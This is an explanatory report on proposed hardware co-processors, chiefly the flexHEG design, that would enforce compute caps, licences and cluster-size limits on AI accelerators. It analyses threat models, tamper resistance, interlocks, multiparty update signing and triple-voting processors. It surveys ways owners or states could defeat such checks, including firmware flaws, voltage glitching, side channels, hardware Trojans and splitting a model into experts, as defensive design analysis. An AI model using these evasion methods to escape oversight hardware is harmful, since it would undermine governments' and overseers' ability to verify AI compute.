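# Secure processor designs for enforcing usage rules on AI chips

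## What an enforcement co-processor must do, and who would attack it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The usual example is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), and the American company NVIDIA leads the market for these. Developers train the largest models on clusters of accelerators, some with more than 100,000 chips, and very few firms can design or make them. This concentration has led several researchers to propose checking compliance with AI rules in the hardware itself. An enforcement co-processor would do this with a separate, smaller processor, beside the accelerator or inside it, that compares the accelerator's use against a set of rules and can block use that breaks them.

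A regulator within one country may not need an enforcement co-processor, since it can ask cloud companies to monitor their customers. But rival states may have no intermediary that both would trust to inspect their AI programmes. To address this problem, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. It pairs accelerators with an enforcement co-processor, which the paper calls a "guarantee processor", and seals both inside a secure enclosure, a physical barrier against tampering.

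Enforcement co-processors are still mostly designs on paper. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the judgement that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals.

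Chip owners today face checks on where their chips are. NVIDIA has expanded its export-compliance programmes, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that cloud operators outside the United States must now run the company's Fleet Intelligence verification tool and accept on-site inspections. Congress is negotiating a Chip Security Act. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, a term broad enough to cover periodic site audits. These measures are meant to address smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An enforcement co-processor would instead apply rules to what a chip computes, and it would have to resist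 people who already evade export rules on that scale.

### Three example rules

A cap on training compute limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) used to train one model. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could try to evade the cap by saving the half-trained model and loading it as the start of a "new" run. They propose holding back any unexplained data from outside for about three months, so that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The co-processors also have to pass their counts to one another along with the data, because a single accelerator in a large run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

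A licence that expires is simpler. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the design into a signed licence that states how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A serial number on the licence prevents the owner from using it twice, and a device number prevents its use on a second chip. Expiry matters because the owner controls every message that reaches the hardware. An owner could block a "stop" signal, but a licence expires without one, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out.

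A limit on cluster size restricts how many accelerators can work together at high speed. One version wires a fixed group of chips together and allows only slow links to anything outside the group. Another encrypts all traffic between chips and hands out decryption keys only for permitted partners, which lets a regulator change the limit later.

### Verifying past use and limiting future use

All three rules can take a weak form or a strong one. In the weak form, the co-processor only keeps trustworthy records, which the owner can use to prove that a past training run stayed under the cap. In the strong form, the co-processor stops a run that exceeds the cap.

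The whole design depends on whether the aim is to prove compliance or enforce it. Signed records make it hard to lie about a workload, but they do not stop a developer from running other software that leaves no record. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that purely software-based schemes can verify but cannot enforce. If the aim is only proof, the owner can install new rules voluntarily, because the proof shows which rules were in force. An owner who dislikes a new rule would decline it, however, so enforcement requires the device to stop working unless it has a recent licence that specifies a minimum software version.

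Enforcement also needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects an intrusion and disables the accelerator before the intruder can remove the rule. Verification needs only a tamper-evident one, which lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has opened it. IBM has long sold cryptographic processors in enclosures that erase the stored secrets when someone breaks in, but nobody has fitted that protection to a chip that runs as hot as an accelerator.

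Enforcement has a political drawback that verification mostly avoids. It gives whoever sets the rules an easy way to exert far-reaching power over other people's machines. Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which owners bind their own devices to a rule for a fixed term, which they cannot shorten, if a rival does the same.

### Terms from hardware security

Two broad kinds of chip could hold the checking logic. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has a circuit fixed at the factory. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has a circuit that the user sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. The rules an ASIC enforces can still be changeable, because it can contain an ordinary processor with replaceable firmware, the low-level code that runs a device.

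The root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour all the other security checks assume, often a small block of circuitry that holds a secret key. Secure boot is a start-up procedure that lets a device run only firmware with a valid signature. Rollback protection adds a version number in protected memory, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old release that has a valid signature but a known vulnerability. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and configuration it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that is isolated from the machine's other software and can attest to what runs inside it.

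An attacker using fault injection deliberately disturbs a chip, for example with a laser or a dip in voltage, to make it compute wrongly. Petrie and Aarne describe its most common use against secure boot, a voltage glitch that makes a false signature pass the check. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or radiation instead of the intended outputs, and attackers usually use it to steal secret keys. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture, before the buyer receives it.

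### What the processor needs

Petrie and Aarne set out what a guarantee processor should have:

- General-purpose logic, because nobody can list in advance every rule that governments will want. As a target for speed, they suggest enough power to recheck the work of one of the 192 compute units on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator.
- Trustworthy measurements of the accelerator's work. Memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power draw can all serve. A reading taken inside the enclosure is worth more than one that passes through parts the owner can reach.
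- The power to block use, without which it can only report.
- A reliable clock, for licences and delays that run by the calendar. A counter of processor cycles is a poor substitute, since an owner could leave chips idle and save up the allowance.
- A secure source of random numbers. The processor needs them for encryption keys, and for spot checks that the owner must not be able to predict.
- Authorised updates. The device should accept new rules only when enough of the named parties have signed them, for instance any *k* out of *n* governments.
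- Auditability by outsiders who trust neither the designer nor the factory. One route is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

It must also resist attack over the network and in the laboratory, and do its cryptography without leaking keys through side channels.

These requirements conflict. Flexible logic and an update route both give an attacker more to attack, and a thief who steals enough signing keys could send every device a rule that permits everything. Removing the flexibility can make flaws harder to fix. Petrie and Aarne consider protecting owners with a minimum level of service that no authority can revoke, but note that nobody could then repair a security hole in it without the owners' cooperation. The choice among FPGAs, fixed chips and several processors that vote depends partly on which of these weaknesses the designer will accept.

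### Who attacks in each setting

An enforcement co-processor may have to resist attacks by its own owner, who could study it in a lab for years. Most hardware security is instead designed to protect a device's owner from outsiders. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught, from overt ones, who cheat openly, and consider four settings.

| Setting | Attacker | Covert or overt | Devices the attacker needs |
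|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI company | Covert | A well-chosen few, or a flaw common to all |
| Treaty verification | A state | Covert | Usually many, all hidden from inspectors |
| Treaty enforcement | A state | Either | Thousands or millions |
| Protection of model weights | Thieves, foreign agents, rogue employees | Either | One |

Under domestic oversight, a company that wants to evade the rules mainly has to worry about its own staff. Any employee might become a whistleblower, so it can involve only a small, trusted group, and it can physically tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A firmware flaw that could pass as an innocent mistake suits it better. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed.

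A state that secretly cheats on a treaty can assign hundreds of specialists to attack the co-processor. It may also have helped design or manufacture the co-processor, as a condition of trusting it, and could have deliberately left a weakness, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. Open cheating does not need to be considered here, because there is nothing left to verify once a state admits the breach.

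Enforcement has to keep working after a state renounces the treaty, when that state no longer cares about broken seals and can assign thousands of experts to defeat the controls on its whole stock of accelerators. A country that hid a backdoor in the co-processor could also shut down a rival's data centres or introduce small errors into their calculations, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Auditability is a requirement in large part because of this risk.

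Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is unusual because the owner wants the protection to work. But a single compromised device can leak a complete model, and discovering the theft afterwards does not undo it.

### Ansari's three tiers and the case for tamper evidence

Ansari groups attackers by capability. Commercial actors mostly attack the logic. They alter firmware where secure boot is weak, reshape workloads to evade a classifier, or exploit mistakes in licence checking. Roots of trust and signed firmware, which high-end accelerators already have in some form, can in principle counter these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups also use side-channel and voltage-glitch attacks, selectively, with equipment anyone can buy. States have access to failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits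 with a focused ion beam.

Ansari then argues that a state's laboratory attacks matter less than they appear to, because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. The more serious danger from a state is a compromised supply chain, in which a single backdoor reaches an entire production run. Ansari concludes that governance hardware must make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips, but need not be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

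This is a sensible standard for domestic oversight and for treaty verification, where the attacker fears discovery. It is much less useful in the other two settings. Ansari also counts hardware off-switches among the core tools of a multilateral treaty, and an off-switch is of little use if it works only while a state wants to avoid discovery. For overt adversaries, Petrie and Aarne call for an enclosure that immediately makes the accelerator useless, but they acknowledge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now.

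### Breaking one device and breaking a fleet

Much of the disagreement is about how much it costs to defeat each additional device after the first. The total cost of defeating *n* devices is roughly *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the one-off cost of finding a method and *c* is the cost of applying it to each device. Exploiting a firmware flaw, stealing a signing key or planting a backdoor may have a very large *F*, but *c* is close to zero, so an attacker who can defeat one device can defeat the whole fleet for little more. A physical attacker has to pay for skilled labour, machine time and ruined chips for every device.

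Ansari's argument depends on *c* staying high, which is plausible for ion-beam editing inside a modern chip but less certain for cruder attacks by a state that doesn't need secrecy. If one modification took a technician a full working day, a thousand technicians could convert 100,000 accelerators in a hundred working days. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those lines modified boards and connections, which is far easier than working inside a chip, but a co-processor added to the board after manufacture would be exposed to the same kind of work. Whether such attacks could scale depends on the per-device cost of defeating today's best enclosures, which Petrie and Aarne call difficult to estimate.

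Some attackers could get around a cap on cluster size without a fleet. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a small number of compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, passing between them the averaged updates from which a model learns. The chips on either side would be untouched and would pass any inspection.

Random inspection is also likely to miss tampering that affects only a few chips. Suppose that an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large stock of chips, that tampering always leaves a visible mark, and that an inspector examines *k* chips at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If the owner has altered one chip in ten, an inspector who examines 30 chips has about a 96% chance of finding an altered one. If the owner has altered 100 chips out of 100,000, the chance falls to about 3%. Tamper evidence is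 therefore much more effective against an attacker who needs most of a data centre than against one who needs a handful of chips.

Designers can make a fleet-wide break harder by giving each device its own keys, so that a secret extracted from one does not unlock the rest. O'Gara and colleagues add that data centres replace accelerators about every two or three years, so an attack that works on one generation may fail on the next if the maker has found and fixed the flaw.

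### Questions to ask of a design

A processor's success in a car, a bank or a cloud data centre doesn't show that it can enforce rules against its own owner. Anyone who wants to borrow its design should first ask which components, keys, factories or companies must behave correctly for it to be secure. They should then ask which attacker it was built to resist, since protection against a remote hacker or a stray cosmic ray may not help against a state with a laboratory. How the design has performed under test matters more than its specification, including what the attackers reached, what access they had, and whether the break would spread to other devices. The last question is how much money and power the design would require, how much it would slow the chip, and how many years of delay it would add. Petrie and Aarne guess that a tolerable increase in cost would be 1–2% in ordinary conditions,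 5% where regulation requires it, and perhaps 20% with high-level backing.

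## The flexHEG proposal and its question about three voting FPGAs

The idea for flexHEG came from David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Petrie and colleagues describe the original vision as a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. It would have no software bugs and would withstand any physical attack, so owners would never have to tell an authority where their chips were or what they were computing. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements, Dalrymple (2025) cited HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs.

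The project released its first memo in July 2024 and revised it in August. The revision, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes a design with four layers: a secure processor that checks compliance, inputs that show the processor what the accelerator is doing, tamper detection with a way to disable the chip, and a power source that keeps the protection running when someone unplugs the machine. The memo rates the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in routine use. The project aimed to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 and eventually to bring every component to at least 7.

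Later that month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) expanded the memo into an interim report. In its design, each accelerator has its own enclosure, which also holds its memory and the secure processor (called the "guarantee processor" in later papers). The report lists eleven questions for further research.

A three-part series followed in 2025. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues gave up much of Dalrymple's vision, at least for early versions. They argued that a chip can't observe malicious intent and that nobody could justify complete trust in a device before it had been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit data centres from time to time, which requires a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The memo's design was meant to make both inspections and registers unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne wrote the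 technical part, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered the uses in treaties.

The return of inspections affects the choice of processor. A device that inspectors will examine doesn't have to withstand every attack on its own, but outsiders must be able to tell whether it is still the device they approved.

### The question and the fear of backdoors

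In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues asked which processor the design should use, and whether there were "good reasons not to use three redundant FPGAs" with two-thirds voting and error detection. The three FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, would run the same checks, and the device would act on any answer that at least two of them gave. Error detection would catch data that had changed by accident. Petrie and colleagues left the question open, but they made FPGAs the default by asking for reasons not to use them.

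The proposal is partly a response to the fear that a rival state has hidden a backdoor in the processor. Petrie and colleagues suggested three ways to reduce that fear:

- Open designs. Auditors check the published circuit and logic against scans of random chips.
- FPGAs. Anyone can audit the configuration file, and the chip's uniform structure may make an unauthorised change easier to spot. Developers can also load differently arranged versions of the same logic, which makes it harder for a factory to plant a useful hardware Trojan.
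- Several makers. Processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and compare their outputs on the device, much as safety-critical systems do with lockstep processors.

Three voting FPGAs from different makers would combine an auditable configuration with a check of each maker's chip against the others. Three copies of one product would protect against random faults but would share any backdoor from the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues also warned that extra processors may give a saboteur more ways to stop the accelerator. Two-of-three voting limits this risk because two uncompromised processors can outvote a compromised one, but a cautious design that halts at any disagreement remains exposed to it.

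Petrie and Aarne repeated the three suggestions in 2025, but they wrote "¾ voting" for three processors where the interim report has ⅔. This is clearly a misprint for two of three. They did not repeat the question about FPGAs. Their specification asks for "FPGA and/or general-purpose processor capability" and the ability to run in lockstep, and they suggest starting from an open-source security chip such as OpenTitan. The 2025 design therefore allows three FPGAs but no longer treats them as the obvious choice.

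### Where the processor could sit

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues favoured a separate chip because they thought that outsiders would find it easier to audit than a processor built into an accelerator with a secret design, and that chip companies could reuse it across products. However, someone could divert accelerators before a factory attached the processors, and then run them without restrictions. A cryptographic pairing, under which an accelerator works only with its own processor, would prevent this. But it would require the designer to change the accelerator, which a separate processor was partly meant to avoid.

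Petrie and Aarne considered a wider range of positions. The table compares six of them, with ratings based on judgement rather than tests.

| Position | Access to data | Difficulty of tampering | Ease of audit | Dependence on manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Best: reads the chip's internal state directly | Highest: signals stay inside the chip | Poor, unless the maker publishes the processor's part of the design | Complete: the accelerator designer must build it in |
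| Chiplet (separate silicon in the same package) | Good: traffic to and from the die | High, though the links between chips offer a target | Better: a separate design that the maker can publish | High: the accelerator's package must have room for it |
| Memory stack | Good: model weights and intermediate results | High: the stacks are hard to manufacture | Better: simpler than an accelerator and similar across brands | High: memory companies must add processors |
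| Network card | Traffic between servers, plus memory reads | Medium: on the data path, but memory reads cross other parts | Good: simpler than a CPU | Moderate: another firm can make it, but operators must adopt it |
| Server-management module | Power use and board status, perhaps memory | Low: off the data path, so an owner can fake readings more easily | Good: a small part with a standard interface | Low: it plugs into an existing socket |
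| Plug-in card | Memory reads and outside measurements | Low: easy to remove or deceive | Good: entirely separate from the accelerator | Low, if the accelerator allows outside devices to read its memory |

The safest positions for the processor are those outsiders have the least power to use. If it is on the accelerator die, the same manufacturing step produces both the accelerator and the processor, so nobody can divert the chip before the processor is in place. But only the accelerator's designer can make that change, and it takes years. Memory stacks currently have little or no programmable computing ability, though Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to improve efficiency.

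A plug-in card is much faster to deploy. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, and a card in a spare slot could use this feature. However, the data passes through several components that the owner can reach, and a sophisticated owner might replace it with false data. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, also blocks these reads, so NVIDIA would have to relax that protection for the card to work in that mode.

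Petrie and Aarne recommend using the network card if a project doesn't have the accelerator maker's help. Network cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they handle the traffic between servers. Data centres can also buy them from a different supplier than the accelerators, as Amazon does for some of its NVIDIA systems.

### The interlock and Amazon's Nitro

A processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside the data path depends on other components for accurate readings. An interlock avoids this by sitting on the data path, so that data and instructions have to pass through it to reach the accelerator. It can record what goes in and out, and hold back anything the guarantee processor has not approved. Petrie and Aarne add that the processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, which requires less information from the chip's designer and less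 trust in the chip's internal workings. This should make the processor easier to adapt to new chip models.

The disadvantage is that the interlock has to handle data at high speed. On NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, about 3 terabytes per second flow between the chip and its memory. The NVLink connections to neighbouring accelerators carry 900 gigabytes per second, and the PCIe connection towards the wider network carries 128. An interlock closer to the chip can monitor more data, but it has to work faster and be replaced sooner as the links improve. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and leaving the rest of the networking to existing circuits.

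The flexHEG proposal models its network-card interlock on Amazon's Nitro system. A cloud server usually runs virtual machines for several customers, who must not be able to read one another's data. Nitro moves security-sensitive work onto a separate card and makes that card the boundary between the virtual machines and everything else. Nitro is good evidence that a card can guard traffic in a large commercial cloud. But Amazon owns both the card and the server, and Nitro mainly guards against customers who connect over a network. An enforcement co-processor would have to guard against the company that runs the data center, which has physical access to the hardware.

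A network card also carries less of an accelerator's traffic than the definition of an interlock requires. NVIDIA's NVL72 system joins 72 Blackwell accelerators in one rack through NVLink, and the network cards carry only the traffic that leaves the rack. Data exchanged between the accelerators, and instructions from the rack's CPUs, could bypass the cards. For the cards to be the only entrance, the secure enclosure would have to surround the whole rack, and the separate storage and management networks would need to be secured too. Failed parts would be awkward to replace in a sealed enclosure of that size.

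Interlocks can still control which racks work together, by controlling the encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne describe the procedure step by step:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can look these up in a local table, or ask an outside authority that may refuse or limit the connection.
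3. It generates a random session key, encrypts this with the public keys of the approved recipients, and sends it to them.
4. The recipients load the session key into their own encryption circuits and can then read the sender's traffic.

A device without the key receives only noise. The scheme uses one key per sender, not one per pair, because AI training often sends the same data to many recipients. A single compromised device can therefore read the traffic of every sender whose key it holds and impersonate those senders. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would expose an impersonator but would not restore the secrecy of the data. Network switches that add up results as they pass them along would also have to become flexHEG devices.

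### How much computing power the processor needs

An interlock can show that data went into an accelerator and came out again, but not that the accelerator did what its owner claims. In the 2025 design, developers therefore declare each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results. This recomputation is why Petrie and Aarne want the processor to match one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip.

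A processor of that size could recheck about 0.5% of the accelerator's work. If it rechecks each block of results with probability 1/192, a developer who falsifies *m* blocks has a (191/192)^*m* chance of escaping detection. That chance is about 99.5% for one block, 37% for 192 blocks and 0.5% for 1,000. A training run involves an enormous number of operations, so a small sample is enough to catch persistent cheating. Sampling is poor protection against a rare but important lie, such as a false statement about where the starting weights came from. The method also fails if the owner can predict which blocks will be rechecked or give the processor false memory contents.

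Even the older H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, and 1/192 of that, about half a per cent, is still about 10 trillion. The small microcontrollers that usually serve as roots of trust are several orders of magnitude slower. A practical design might use a small, simple chip to hold the keys and a larger one to recheck the work. Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power than their target could be workable.

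The target is harder to meet with three voting FPGAs. If the vote covers the rechecks, all three FPGAs must repeat the same work, so each needs the full computing power. They could divide the samples between them and cover three times as much, but their outputs would then differ and a voter could not compare them. Voting only on a few decisions, such as whether to accept an update or release a key, would take much less computing power.

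The amount of memory needed depends on the rule. For a cap on training compute, each device keeps a list of every accelerator that contributed to its data and the number of operations each one performed. A single running total would count some work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second chip that performs 1,000, and then gets it back, simple addition gives 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list with a million entries would take about 30 megabytes, which is easily manageable.

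A full record of operations is far larger. Each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes per second, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte per second, and a cluster of a million would produce ten. No single device could store that for long, so the processors would each have to store part of the record and pass on summaries. How to do this for complicated rules is still a research problem.

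### The cost of encrypting the traffic

Encryption is the other heavy task. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects any change to it. Its AES-256 cipher applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they approximate as 50 operations per byte. Checking for changes adds roughly half as many, for a total of 75. Multiplying that total by the traffic and dividing by the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second gives the share of its computing power that encryption would need.

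| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |
| NVLink, to neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 TB | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |

The report's printed formula for PCIe repeats the 3-terabyte memory figure by mistake, but its result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues assumed 60 operations per byte for encryption alone, which also gave about 3% for NVLink.

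These order-of-magnitude estimates assume that a step of encryption takes as much computing power as a step of 8-bit arithmetic, although a circuit built for AES could be considerably more efficient. Even so, they help rule out some options. If computing power is a fair guide to cost, encrypting the NVLink traffic would exceed the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think tolerable in ordinary conditions but stay within the 5% they think tolerable under regulation. Encrypting all memory traffic would exceed both limits. Encrypting what leaves through PCIe is affordable, and modern network cards can already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second. If three processors all encrypted the NVLink traffic so that a voter could compare the results, the share of computing power needed would rise from 3% to about 10%.

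In principle, delay is less of a worry than computing power. AES-GCM generates a stream of scrambled bits that does not depend on the message, so a circuit can prepare the stream in advance and combine it with the data on arrival, adding almost no delay. However, each message needs a number that the sender never uses again with the same key. A single repetition may let an attacker work out secret information, so the processor's design would have to prevent repeats even after a crash or a deliberate reset.

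If encrypting all the traffic took too many resources, the devices could authenticate a random selection of it instead. Two devices would share a secret that determines which blocks carry a genuine authentication code, and the rest would carry fakes. An attacker who altered a block would not know whether the receiver could detect the change. This would take far fewer resources, but anyone on the network could read the data, and some alterations would get through. Petrie and Aarne concede that this approach makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

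### Who can approve an update

A flexHEG device would hold a list of *n* authorised signers and require at least *k* of them to approve an update, instead of relying on the manufacturer's signature alone. The processor computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then tests each signature against the hash, ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid approvals.

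Choosing *k* is the difficult part. A thief needs *k* keys to force an update through, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign. With five governments and *k* = 3, a thief with three keys could rewrite the rules, and any three governments could block a change. With *k* = 5, a thief would need every key, but one hostile government or one lost key could block all updates, including urgent security fixes. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might require a smaller one.

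If licences expire and also need *k* signatures, a group large enough to block an update can stop every device by withholding signatures until the current licences run out. An irrevocable minimum level of service would prevent this. The interim report suggested that the only rule at this level be a limit on cluster size. Petrie and colleagues also considered a softer incentive to update, in which up-to-date devices would not work with outdated ones, but they doubted it would be strong enough.

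An update can also change the list of signers or the value of *k*. This lets new countries join, but it also lets any group that gathers *k* signatures once remove all the other signers. Dalrymple's original vision would have prevented this by limiting what future updates could do. Petrie and colleagues concluded that such limits were probably infeasible for early versions. The limits would require a precise formal definition of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could ever change it.

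Multiparty approval is therefore easy to program but hard to organise. Ansari rates a more ambitious related scheme as speculative. It would require several governments to sign before a large training run could begin, but it has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what to do when a signatory fails to respond. In a design with three voting processors, each processor must also check the signatures itself. If a shared component loaded updates into all three, an attacker would only have to get a malicious update past that component.

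### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor as an IP block, a reusable circuit design that companies can build into larger chips, would take 10 to 40 person-years. Studying existing processors for the same job would take another two to four. Their estimates for all the separate projects, including a tamper-evident enclosure and the software to describe and check workloads, total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. They put the budget for the whole effort at $10 million to $100 million.

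Deployment would take longer than design if the processor had to be part of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerators. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If it started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in chip production would push these dates back, because older chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer.

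Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread deployment. Retrofits could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a new network card or a firmware update could reach data centres in two to four years if the components prove easy to integrate. Their target was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. A project that began in December 2026 would miss that target even on the fastest of these estimates.

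### Objections and replies

Ansari objects that flexHEG concentrates enforcement in one processor, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Three voting processors would partly address this, since an attacker would have to corrupt at least two. But they would still share an enclosure, an interlock, a set of signing keys and a vote-counting circuit, and a flaw in any of these could defeat all three.

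Ansari also complains that the published literature has not addressed the slowdown from sending all of a chip's traffic through the guarantee processor. That is slightly too harsh, because the encryption estimates cover part of the slowdown. But those estimates are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out the delay from inspecting data, holding it in a buffer and waiting for approval. Small delays could add up in a training run where thousands of accelerators repeatedly wait for one another. A test on a working cluster would give a better answer than more calculations.

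Another worry is that the processor gives attackers a new target with deep access to the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues accept this, but reply that the processor should use the simplest well-tested design available, that open publication would help researchers find flaws, and that compulsory updates would fix them. The processor could also block suspicious instructions aimed at the accelerator. This is a reasonable defence against outside hackers, but it is less convincing against an owner or a state, who could keep any flaw they found secret.

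Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEG would add little to governments' existing powers, because it would apply to data-centre chips, not personal devices, and because cloud companies can already do the monitoring within one country. The second reason is much weaker across borders, where a government has no authority over foreign cloud companies but might gain some over foreign chips.

Developers may also be able to avoid some rules without attacking the processor. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model made up of several "expert" networks that rarely communicate. Each group of chips might train one expert and appear to be running a small, permitted job. The researchers expect that dividing a model into smaller experts would harm its performance, and that regulators could adjust the limits to compensate. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10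 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but they weaken the assumption that large models need fast links between all their chips.

### Prototypes

The best-documented prototypes demonstrate parts of the idea. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all of their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes and can help identify the type of work, but a device that takes them from outside only monitors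 the accelerator and does not act as an interlock.

In an undated entry on PL Network, a team building open, tamper-proof computing hardware says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues. It has also held workshops and raised philanthropic seed funding. The entry gives no test results.

In April 2026, Ansari still placed flexHEG's verification functions at readiness level 2 or 3, the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The demonstrations suggest that this is a little low for some components, though not for the complete design. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple published by the think tank IFP, proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million to reach level 5 or 6, at which a prototype works in a realistic setting. The hope in the 2024 memo was to reach level 7 or above.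 None of these accounts describes a prototype with three voting processors, so the evidence for and against that arrangement must come from systems built for other purposes.

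## Lockstep and voting processors

Cars, aircraft and satellites often run the same program on several processors in case one produces a wrong result. A common cause is a soft error, in which a particle of radiation flips a stored bit without damaging the chip. A lockstep processor detects soft errors by running the same instructions on two or more cores and comparing their outputs. Triple modular redundancy uses three copies and takes the majority output. Petrie and Aarne cite lockstep as a precedent for comparing several guarantee processors inside one flexHEG device.

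### Two cores detect a fault, three can outvote it

The chip designer Arm offers two-core lockstep in its Cortex-R processors, which have shipped in more than 1.5 billion devices. Both cores receive the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs on every clock cycle. A mismatch means something has gone wrong but doesn't show which core is right, so the device has to reset both cores or return them to a saved state, which typically takes milliseconds. Electronic Design's *How Does Lockstep Architecture Enhance MCU Performance?* describes a lockstep system continuing with the healthy core's output after a fault, but with two cores this works only if another test identifies the healthy one.

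An enforcement co-processor could block the accelerator after any mismatch. This is safe, but the interruptions may be expensive. If each device in a cluster of 100,000 had one accidental mismatch every ten years, the cluster would have about 27 a day, and each could interrupt a training run. Two cores are still attractive where power, cost and space are tight. Antmicro's *Dual core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) makes this case for adding two-core lockstep to an open-source processor core.

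A third core lets the device identify the faulty one and keep working. Iturbe, Venu and colleagues (2016), in *A Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) ARM Cortex-R5 Processor*, describe a design that adds a third Cortex-R5 core and an "assist unit" to manage the vote. It works as follows:

1. The processor reads each instruction from shared memory and sends a copy to all three cores.
2. On every clock cycle, a voter takes the majority value of the three outputs and passes it to memory and the chip's other connections. A wrong output from one core goes no further than the voter.
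3. A separate circuit looks for disagreement. If one core differs from the other two, the processor can correct the error. If all three differ, it enters a safe state.
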